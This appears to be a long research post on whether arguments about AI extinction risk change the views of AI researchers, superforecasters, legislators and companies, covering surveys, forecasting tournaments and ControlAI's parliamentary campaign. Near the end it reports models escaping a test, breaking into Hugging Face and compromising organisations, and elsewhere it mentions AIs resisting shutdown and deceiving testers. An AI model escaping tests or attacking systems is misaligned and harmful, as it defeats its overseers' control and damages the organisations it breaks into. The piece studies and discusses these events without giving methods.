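Ruth might send an argument about AI risk to a specialist who made up their mind years ago. The evidence so far doesn't show that strong arguments move AI researchers or good forecasters more than they move the public, even though researchers can judge the technical steps better than most people and good forecasters are used to revising their estimates. At the Harvard event, the ten self-described experts did not raise their estimates, and forecasters who argued with each other for weeks or months ended up nearly as far apart as they began. But most of these studies could not have detected a modest change, and some prominent researchers did change their minds after seeing what new AI systems could do.

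### Three warnings and a neutral article

Field randomly assigned the AI experts in his survey to read one of four short passages, three of which were warnings. In one, Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that people will fail to give advanced AI the right goals. Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* warned mostly about other technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth passage was the neutral magazine article. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

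Experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's passage the most plausible, though it didn't clearly change their views more than the others did. One objected that a passage's forecasts resembled the old habit of extrapolating computer power until it matches the human brain, and another wrote that nobody with a scientific mind would extend a trend line that way.

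Field's experiment was too small to support his suggestion that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they split evenly. Suppose their answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as they did before the reading, and each person's answers before and after the reading correlated at 0.8. The experiment could then reliably detect only a difference of about half a point or more between everyone who read a warning and everyone who read the neutral article. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines moved the public by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a scale of the same length. Field would probably have missed an effect of that size among experts.

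### Tools and agents

The survey is more useful for understanding why an argument might fail. Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own tended to think that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Experts who expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Someone who thinks of future AIs as tools may find an argument about AIs resisting shutdown irrelevant, however well the advocate makes it.

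These clusters are only tendencies. Of all the experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. An expert who tells an advocate that the danger is exaggerated may still think it is important.

Less worried experts also knew less about AI safety research. Only 21% of the sample knew at least fairly well what "instrumental convergence" means (the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gain resources). Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the rest.

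Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity and that advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. That may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who were much more familiar with the concepts and much more worried, so they could account for a good part of the correlation between familiarity and worry. Half the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge, though most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", so a sceptic who has never heard the term may still have considered the idea and rejected it.

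### Interviews with 97 researchers

Experts have more chance to raise objections in a long conversation than when reading a five-minute passage. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, including 92 chosen from people who had submitted papers to two major machine-learning conferences. Gates asked when they expected AI with roughly human abilities, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and what they thought of two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

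The researchers were divided on both arguments. Some expected engineers to solve the first problem in the normal course of their work, or to catch it in testing. Others thought that nobody would design an AI with goals that created such an incentive.

Gates contacted the researchers again five to six months later. 51% said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it led them to do something new at work. The response rate was 95%, so dropouts can't explain much of this result.

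These figures are encouraging for a single conversation, but they are self-reports, and there was no control group. A "lasting effect" could be small, or could even mean that someone had become more confident in their objections. Jordan and colleagues' surveys also showed that people are poor judges of how their own views have changed. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 researchers who were asked said they had changed their mind about something, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their mind.

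The transcripts provide one measure of whether researchers changed their minds that doesn't depend on their own judgement. Thirty researchers said at some point that AGI would never happen, and nine of these also gave a date for it. In the four transcripts that the analysts checked, the date came later in the conversation, which suggests a change of mind. However, four of the nine dates were more than 200 years away, so some researchers may have named a date only to give the interviewer an answer.

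Gates could have added a control group without turning anyone away by interviewing a random half of the volunteers immediately and the other half six months later. Asking everyone for their views just before the second round would have separated the effect of the interview from the effect of that year's news about AI.

An expert who accepts the arguments may still not act on them. Of the 55 researchers who discussed whether they might work on making AI safe, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those said they would need to learn more or have a specific research question or an incentive. Researchers who weren't interested often said that they had other priorities or that it wasn't their problem to solve. A well-defined technical problem might do more to get some of these researchers working on safety than another argument about extinction.

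### A tournament for forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and gave participants a financial reason to persuade each other. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had predicted world events unusually well, and 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI. They estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and explained their reasons to one another.

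The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy, so for distant questions it rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say and gave prizes for good written explanations.

At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Participants learned a good deal about each other's views but did not converge, as the ideal reasoners in Aumann's theorem would.

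Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions whose answers would come too late to embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. An unbiased forecaster who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. Overestimating how many others agree is better evidence of a mistake, but it doesn't show that the mistake caused the high forecasts.

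Participants gave more mundane reasons. One recalled that experts and superforecasters had already been taking part for months by the time they exchanged views, and that nobody was required to post. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such a complicated subject. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complained that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. In his account, quoted at length on Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and they came to think the problem might be solvable. He suspected that they had other objections that never came up.

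After the tournament, the institute asked some participants for their estimate of extinction on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| From any cause, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The two questions defined extinction slightly differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, the superforecasters' estimate was more than four times higher when they assumed that AGI would arrive, though it remained far below the experts'. Convincing a superforecaster that AGI is coming might therefore raise her P(doom) by less than one percentage point.

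Very low estimates are also sensitive to the format of the question. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, because they had firmer views or were more used to working with probabilities. If even a small part of the effect carried over to them, some of the low figures would reflect the format of the question.

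The results did move one outsider, Alexander, who lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% after reading about the tournament. He felt some obligation to defer to such a well-qualified group. But he felt less inclined to defer after reading McCluskey's account of the sceptics' arguments, which he thought were poor.

### Eight weeks of argument

Alexander wondered whether the participants had spent too little time on AI. The institute had by then finished a second study that addressed this, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, and had them work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the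 study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Participants read background material, held video calls and tried to find out exactly where they disagreed.

They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| Group | Median hours of work | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
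|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% |

Almost all the movement in percentage points was on the concerned side, but the two changes look more alike in odds. The concerned group's median odds fell from 1:3 to 1:4, as if its members had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.75. The sceptics' median rose as if they had seen evidence with a ratio of 1.2, which is only slightly higher than the ratio in the earlier example of a single argument that Ruth can't check.

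Even these changes may have had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A control group that gave its estimates twice without discussion would have helped separate the effect of such news from that of the arguments.

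Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well. The groups also agreed that powerful AI is probably coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about what happens next. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Their forecasts were closer for the chance that AI causes a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a halving of the population, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

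Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps than the sceptics did.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because anyone who predicts a break with history has no precedent to cite. Another replied that this was probably true but didn't make the theory more reliable. The second reader wrote that if a long argument fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough. Superforecasters would also lose little by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%, whereas many people who work on AI safety find meaning in thinking that it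 is high.

This objection has some merit, but the institute chose these sceptics because they strongly disagreed with the concerned group. Many had probably already heard the main arguments in some form and rejected them. Their resistance is therefore weaker evidence of how forecasters in general would respond.

Scholars in other adversarial collaborations sometimes do change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had worked with an academic opponent whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Many of them had run studies together and could see new results, whereas the AI forecasters were arguing about events decades away.

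### What would narrow the gap?

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, preferably ones that could be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant by only about 1.2 percentage points, out of 22.7.

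Individual participants had more to learn from such questions. For someone whose estimate is 25%, the answer to a question that Rosenberg and colleagues would consider fairly informative might have a 20% chance of lowering that estimate to 6.2% and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%. The weighted average is 25%, as Bayes' rule requires.

The same rule explains why two people may not expect the answer to an informative question to bring their estimates closer. Suppose a concerned person at 25% and a sceptic at 1% agree on the probability of each answer. Averaged over the possible answers, the concerned person's later estimate is still 25% and the sceptic's is still 1%, so the expected gap between them is at least 24 points, however much the answer changes each estimate.

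A question can be expected to narrow the gap between two forecasters' estimates of AI risk only if they disagree about its answer. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 25% and sees a 50% chance that testers will find a dangerous capability. She would move to 32% if they do and 18% if they don't. The other puts the risk at 1% and the chance of a finding at 10%, and he would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. An observer who puts the chance of a finding at 30%, halfway between theirs, expects her to end up at 22.2% on average and him at 2%. The expected gap is about 20 points, down from 24, because whatever the testers report, one of the forecasters will have thought it less likely than the observer did.

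An advocate looking for common ground with a sceptic should therefore ask about near-term predictions on which the two differ. The sceptics in this study were typically unmoved by theory but said that real demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour would change their minds. The questions most likely to shift their views concerned lethal technologies and AIs that seek power in harmful ways, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI do what people intend. Economic effects and many popular measures of AI progress mattered little to either group.

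Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted peer's change of view suggests new information, though people may also want to fit in. One respected sceptic who changes her mind might therefore influence others in her circle. A study that assigns arguments to individuals and never lets them talk to their colleagues would miss this influence.

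### Did events do what arguments did not?

Between 2022 and 2025, AI improved faster than most of the tournament's participants had predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

| What AI did | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reached its actual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
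| Reached its actual score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reached its actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts did better on all four. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would make the four together about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But faster progress in language models probably caused all four. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is roughly between 2 and 4. Superforecasters have good reason to take the experts' views on AI progress more seriously, though by much less than a ratio of 65 would suggest.

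It is less clear that superforecasters should raise their estimates of extinction risk. Across all 38 questions with known answers, they and the experts were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had been even more overoptimistic about some climate technologies. People who forecast the near term well did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The answers about AGI also showed that a superforecaster can expect powerful AI and still think extinction unlikely.

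When the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they mostly didn't want to change their estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten. Over roughly the same period, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a forecasting site anyone can join, rose from 6% to 15%. Some of the rise may have come from new and more worried members.

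Researchers need to survey the same people repeatedly to find out whether events change their minds. The institute began doing so in June 2025 with a panel of over 300 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The first three surveys covered AI's progress and its effects on science and society, so they can't show changes in P(doom). They give a starting point for measuring later changes in views on these topics. For example, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that by the end of 2030 AI would do so well on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, that the test would no longer be useful.

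The experts expected large changes, but more slowly than the heads of AI companies have predicted. The median expert thought that by 2040 AI would have affected society about as much as electricity or the car did, and experts gave a 32% chance that its impact would at least match that of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. But the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. An expert can, without contradiction, expect AI to master hard mathematics and doubt that it will soon do every office job.

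Some of the panel's questions are poor measures of what experts believe. One asked them to predict what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. The institute at first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. If the figure rises in a later survey, experts may have changed their own view of AI, or only their view of their colleagues.

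### Two scientists who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio both began warning that AI might endanger humanity. Their accounts can suggest what changes an expert's mind, but two cases can't show how often that happens.

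Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had been trying to understand how brains learn, and had come to suspect that large AI models learn better. He explained in interviews that a model can store far more knowledge than any one person has, despite having fewer connections than a brain, and that many copies of it can share at once what each has learned. So he seems to have changed his mind in response to events, through an argument he largely worked out himself.

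Bengio has said that he read Russell's book on the subject, *Human Compatible*, years before he changed his mind but didn't take the danger seriously enough, and that wanting to feel good about his work made the danger easier to ignore. After ChatGPT came out, he concluded that human-level AI might be years or a couple of decades away, much sooner than he had thought. He also began to think about what this would mean for his children and grandchild.

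Both men described their changes of mind after the fact, and memory is unreliable. They are also well known partly because they changed their minds, while researchers who saw the same systems and stayed calm attract less notice. LeCun, who knew the technology as well as they did and remained unconvinced, is an exception. The timing is uncertain too, because a scientist with a reputation to protect may change his mind well before he says so publicly.

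If Bengio's account is right, an argument can seem to fail and still influence someone years later, once an event makes it concrete. A survey taken a month after the person read the argument would show no effect. But Bengio might have become just as worried after ChatGPT without having read Russell.

Researchers could test whether an argument about AI risk prepares AI scientists to see what later results mean. They would give a random half of a large group a clear argument about the risk and the other half an article on something else. They would ask everyone for their P(doom) a week later, and again after the next AI result that surprises the field. If the argument has this effect, the two halves would give similar answers the first time and different answers the second time.

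## Can outreach to legislatures and companies be tested?

If an advocate convinces Ruth, he still needs the minister to listen to her, and then the cabinet and Parliament to agree. An institution's position depends on more than its members' beliefs. A member of parliament may vote against a bill she likes if her party tells her to, or support one she doubts in exchange for a colleague's vote on something else.

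Institutions are also harder to experiment on. There is one House of Commons, with 650 members, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. Members talk to each other, so a briefing for one may reach several others. And if a campaign puts members off with a clumsy script, it can't replace them with new ones, as a researcher can recruit new participants after a failed survey. Even so, a campaign can test whether its briefings win support.

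### Briefing members in random order

A small campaign can't brief all of a legislature's 650 members at once, so it can choose at random who comes first. Suppose it randomly picks 200 members to brief in the spring and another 200 to brief in the autumn. In the summer, before contacting the second group, it counts how many members of each group have signed a public statement about AI risk, which any member can sign at any time. Both groups have followed the same news, so an AI accident in May can't by itself explain a difference between them.

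If 2% of members would sign without an invitation and 8% with one, about 200 members per group are enough to detect the difference reliably, by the same method as the earlier sample-size calculations. Comparing two scripts takes far more members. If one script wins over 8% and the other 10%, the campaign needs about 3,200 members per group, or nearly ten times the membership of the House of Commons in total. If the campaign split all 650 MPs between two scripts, it could reliably detect only a Gap as large as 8% versus 15%. It would do better to compare scripts in a survey or on local councillors, and use Parliament to test whether briefings work at all.

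The 8% has to be the share of everyone invited. Members who accept an invitation are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore it, so comparing members who came with members who didn't would overstate the campaign's effect. If one member in eight accepts, and half of those who accept sign when they otherwise wouldn't have, the invitations raise the share who sign by about six percentage points.

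Campaigners can brief the 50 members they most need to see as usual and draw lots only for the other 600. That way, the lottery doesn't force them to leave a powerful committee chair until the autumn.

### When members talk to each other

Members who sign may persuade colleagues who are still waiting, an effect called spillover. The waiting group's signatures then rise too, and the comparison understates what the campaign achieved. To measure this, the campaign could divide the House into groups of members who talk mostly among themselves, perhaps by region. It would then brief half the members in some groups, chosen at random, and nobody in the others. The results might look like this:

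| Members | Share who sign |
|---|---|
| Briefed | 10% |
| Not briefed, in a group where half were | 5% |
| In a group where nobody was briefed | 2% |

Briefed members are five percentage points more likely to sign than their unbriefed neighbours, and eight points more likely than members of groups where no one was briefed. The spillover is the three-point difference between the unbriefed neighbours and members of those groups.

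A simpler design is to brief either everyone in a group or no one, but members of a group tend to act alike, so each adds less information. With m members in each group and a correlation of ρ between them, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.05, the campaign needs about 290 members on each side of the comparison instead of 200, and the House has enough members for that. With a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 390 on each side, and the House is too small.

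The campaign should draw lots within each party, so that both groups have the same mix of parties. If it assigned whole parties to one group or the other, any difference in signatures could come from the parties' politics. A member and her staff should be assigned together, because a staff researcher who attends a briefing will probably tell her about it.

### Who gets a meeting

Researchers have run experiments on officials, sometimes without the officials knowing. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with an American political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. These members had all donated to political campaigns, but the organisation told only a randomly chosen group of offices about the donations. The offices that were told gave the visitors more access to senior people. Among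 offices that thought the visitors were ordinary constituents, only 2.4% made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available, according to a press report quoted on Election Law Blog.

Donors may not have an advantage everywhere. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five American states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. Both results may be right, since the law requires governments to answer such requests, while a congressional office can choose whom to meet.

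Advocates who meet only junior assistants will persuade few legislators, though meeting a legislator doesn't guarantee agreement. Advocates could copy the method by randomly varying one line of their meeting request, so that half the offices hear from a constituent and half from a scientist, and recording who comes to the meeting.

### Brazilian mayors

The experiment closest to the parliamentary design took place in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session, where an instructor presented research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

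Surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of municipalities in the control group used reminders, and a mayor's attendance raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Averaged over all invited mayors, including those who didn't attend, the increase was about four points. The standard error of the attendance estimate was 5.3 points, so it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, and the true effect of attending could be anywhere from nothing to about 21 points.

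The evidence that beliefs changed is firmer. Attendance made both mayors' and tax officials' estimates of how well the letters work about 20% more accurate. What one person learned at a conference therefore seems to have reached colleagues.

This policy was easy to promote. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, a third of municipalities already used them, and a Brazilian mayor can introduce them without parliamentary approval. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that recommending the letters without presenting any research would have worked as well. A law that restricts AI companies has powerful opponents, and nobody can run a trial to test whether it prevents extinction.

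In a separate experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated the effect of a programme for young children before and after seeing a study's result. On average they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the result, though about a quarter of them didn't change their estimates at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, but much less than Bayes' rule requires. A study almost 11 times as large as another got less than twice the weight. The researchers found no sign that officials favoured results that confirmed what they already thought.

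### Good news and bad news

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared researchers with policymakers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. The policymakers expected development programmes to work better and were more certain of this, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Both groups changed their estimates more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse, and both paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

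Hjort and colleagues looked for the same preference for good news and didn't find it. Vivalt and Coville's test was better because they varied the results at random and recorded how sure people were. But at the workshops, their enumerators could survey people only during breaks and reached 162 of 526 eligible participants.

If the preference is real and extends to AI, a minister who has promised growth from AI may respond less to a warning than to an equally strong reassurance. This is a guess, because good news in these studies meant that a programme to help people worked well. People also took more account of precision when they saw the size of the study instead of the equivalent margin of error, and this result is easier to use. An advocate who tells Ruth that a model deceived its testers could therefore say how many attempts there were and how many involved deception.

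### Cities that ignored their own trials

Officials can accept evidence and still not act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested better-worded letters and emails, for example to get people to pay overdue fines. The cities had helped design the messages, which were cheap and had already passed legal review, but they later used the tested message in only 27% of cases.

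The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had seemed to make things worse. Whether the city had been sending that kind of letter before the trial mattered far more. Cities adopted the new wording 67% of the time for existing letters and 12% of the time for new ones. Experts who predicted the results expected a gap of about 11 points instead of 55.

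Forgetting doesn't seem to explain this, because 14 of the 15 staff members who said they remembered their trial's result recalled it correctly. DellaVigna and colleagues think the main cause is inertia. A city that already sends a letter only has to change the wording, but someone has to take charge of sending a new one. The trials didn't randomise which letters were new, so new and existing letters may have differed in other ways. However, the gap was about as large when the researchers compared letters within the same city.

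For an advocate, this suggests asking an institution to change something it already does. An amendment to a bill Parliament is debating may be easier to win than a new law, even if the same argument supports both.

### What ControlAI's signatures show

The best-documented attempt to persuade legislators about AI risk is by ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its staff brief UK parliamentarians, usually one at a time, and ask them to sign a statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that 125 had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff worked on this. Of the politicians who weren't yet supporters when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed.

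These figures don't show how many politicians would have signed anyway. The 48.5% covers only those who agreed to a meeting, and some of the 125 signed without one. The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that ControlAI signed up about 94 parliamentarians a year, slightly more than the 87 a year who joined a campaign for a referendum on the European Union. This compares only how fast the campaigns gained supporters. The other campaigns asked for different things in different decades, and they don't show what MPs would have done about AI without ControlAI.

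Even the rate depends on which start date is used. The post counts from December 2024, but García Martínez, who heads ControlAI's parliamentary work, says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that briefings started in September. Counting from then lowers the rate to about 75 a year. The post was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. It discloses this and recommends that donors give ControlAI more money.

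lgonza argues that ControlAI must have been the major contributor because legislators have acknowledged extinction risk so publicly only in the UK. This is some evidence, but the UK differs from other countries in more than having ControlAI. It also has a government AI Security Institute with an international reputation, which its politicians can consult.

García Martínez describes what looks like spillover. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and the number then grew steadily to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and members found it easier to join when they saw people they trusted involved. If supporters influenced unbriefed colleagues, comparing briefed with unbriefed members would have understated the campaign's effect. But growing public interest in AI could have produced the same acceleration, and she names deepfakes and the pace of AI development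 as outside causes.

When ControlAI first showed the statement to a number of MPs and staffers, they wrongly predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it.

It is less clear what signers believe, since an MP with a P(doom) of 1% could sign the statement. It mentions extinction only in noting that scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority. It also claims that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

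Some of ControlAI's influence is visible without a control group. Lord Hunt thanked it for its support when he opened a House of Lords debate in January 2026 (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI also drafted the bill to prohibit superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). That text wouldn't exist without ControlAI, although someone else might have written a similar one.

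It is unclear whether any of this will change the law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). lgonza counts at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry over five quarters, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI.

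ControlAI could still run a randomised test, though probably not at Westminster, where its campaign is now well known. By March 2026, it was also briefing legislators in Canada, Germany and the United States, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In the next legislature it approaches, ControlAI could invite members in random order. García Martínez gave about eight introductory briefings a month, so the 25 or so meetings in the design above would take about three months.

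### Events as a rival cause

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. In September, an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. ControlAI's own Andrea Miotti credits Coxon with alerting lawmakers around the world (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

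If he is right, many of them might have acted that month without ever having met ControlAI. The briefings may also have prepared them to understand the news and given them a bill to support. If ControlAI had briefed members in random order, it could have told the difference. Suppose that 8% of briefed members and 2% of waiting members had signed before the incidents. If 14% and 8% had signed afterwards, the news would have added six points in both groups, and the briefings would not have changed how members reacted to it. If 20% and 8% had signed, the news would have added twelve points among briefed members and six among waiting members.

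Politicians' own explanations don't show whether outreach influenced them. Later in 2026, Burnham told a committee of lawmakers that AI was at a "tipping point" (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). He cited the AI Security Institute, which believes AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it, though it isn't certain. He also disclosed that someone had used AI tools to help attack a government department's computers. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office too, but a leader who wants to sound authoritative will usually credit his own experts instead of a campaign group.

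### Do institutions feel consistency pressure?

People tend to stick to views they have stated publicly, and advocates often hope that governments and companies will too. ControlAI relies on this in its statement when it reminds the government of its promise to pass a comprehensive AI law. The promise, made under the previous Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, has given critics something to quote but hasn't yet led to a law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that peers have complained about the law's absence. Burnham may find it easier to drop the promise than Starmer would have, since he didn't make it.

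Companies can also abandon written commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September, after the summer's incidents, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow capability advances so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed that the industry needs to "pace the frontier" and said that this had been a main topic of discussion inside his company (The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security*, 2026).

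Anthropic's positions in February and September are compatible, although it seems to have moved away from restraint and then back towards it. A company may think that pausing alone achieves nothing while its rivals carry on, and still want all of them to slow down together. A researcher who records only whether Anthropic favours slowing down would count two changes of mind where there may have been none, and might conclude from them that its written pledge did little to constrain it.

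Inertia in an institution can look like pressure to stay consistent. In the American cities, the new letters could disappear without anyone defending the old way. Giving a minister a new fact to cite won't help if no official is responsible for acting on her decision.

A test would need many institutions of the same kind, such as local councils. A researcher could ask a random half of them to pass a mild resolution on AI safety, and a year later ask all of them to pass a stronger one. If the councils asked twice passed the stronger resolution more often, early commitment would be a likely reason, though they would also have spent more time on the subject.

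### Why did the companies change position?

There are at least four explanations for the companies' changes of position, and each would leave different traces:

| Explanation | How it fits the events | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The incidents convinced leaders that the danger was greater than they had thought | Internal risk estimates that rose before the public statements |
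| Competition | No company wants to slow down alone | Companies that slow down only when their rivals do |
| Staff pressure | Employees were warning publicly that AI could kill everyone | Changes that match what staff had already asked for |
| Public relations | The calls for pacing followed weeks of bad publicity | Statements with no costly action behind them |

Competition is the best-supported explanation for February, because Anthropic's new condition refers to its competitors. It doesn't explain September on its own, since the companies were competing just as hard in the spring. The other three explanations are hard to separate by timing, because the break-ins, the publicity, Coxon's resignation and the calls for pacing all came within about two months. They probably also influenced one another. For example, employees who were already worried could point to the incidents when they argued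 with their managers.

Costly actions are better evidence of motives than statements are. If a company delays a profitable model, it is less likely to be acting only for public relations, although it may fear lawsuits more than extinction. Meeting minutes and internal forecasts written before the company's public statements would be even better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

Advocates can't learn much by randomising which companies they approach. Suppose an advocate picks three of the six leading companies at random and briefs them. The best result he could get is that all three adopt his policy and the other three don't. But if the briefings had no effect and three companies were going to adopt the policy anyway, he would still have a 1 in 20 chance of picking those three, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. The companies also watch each other closely,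 so the three he didn't brief would soon know what he had said.

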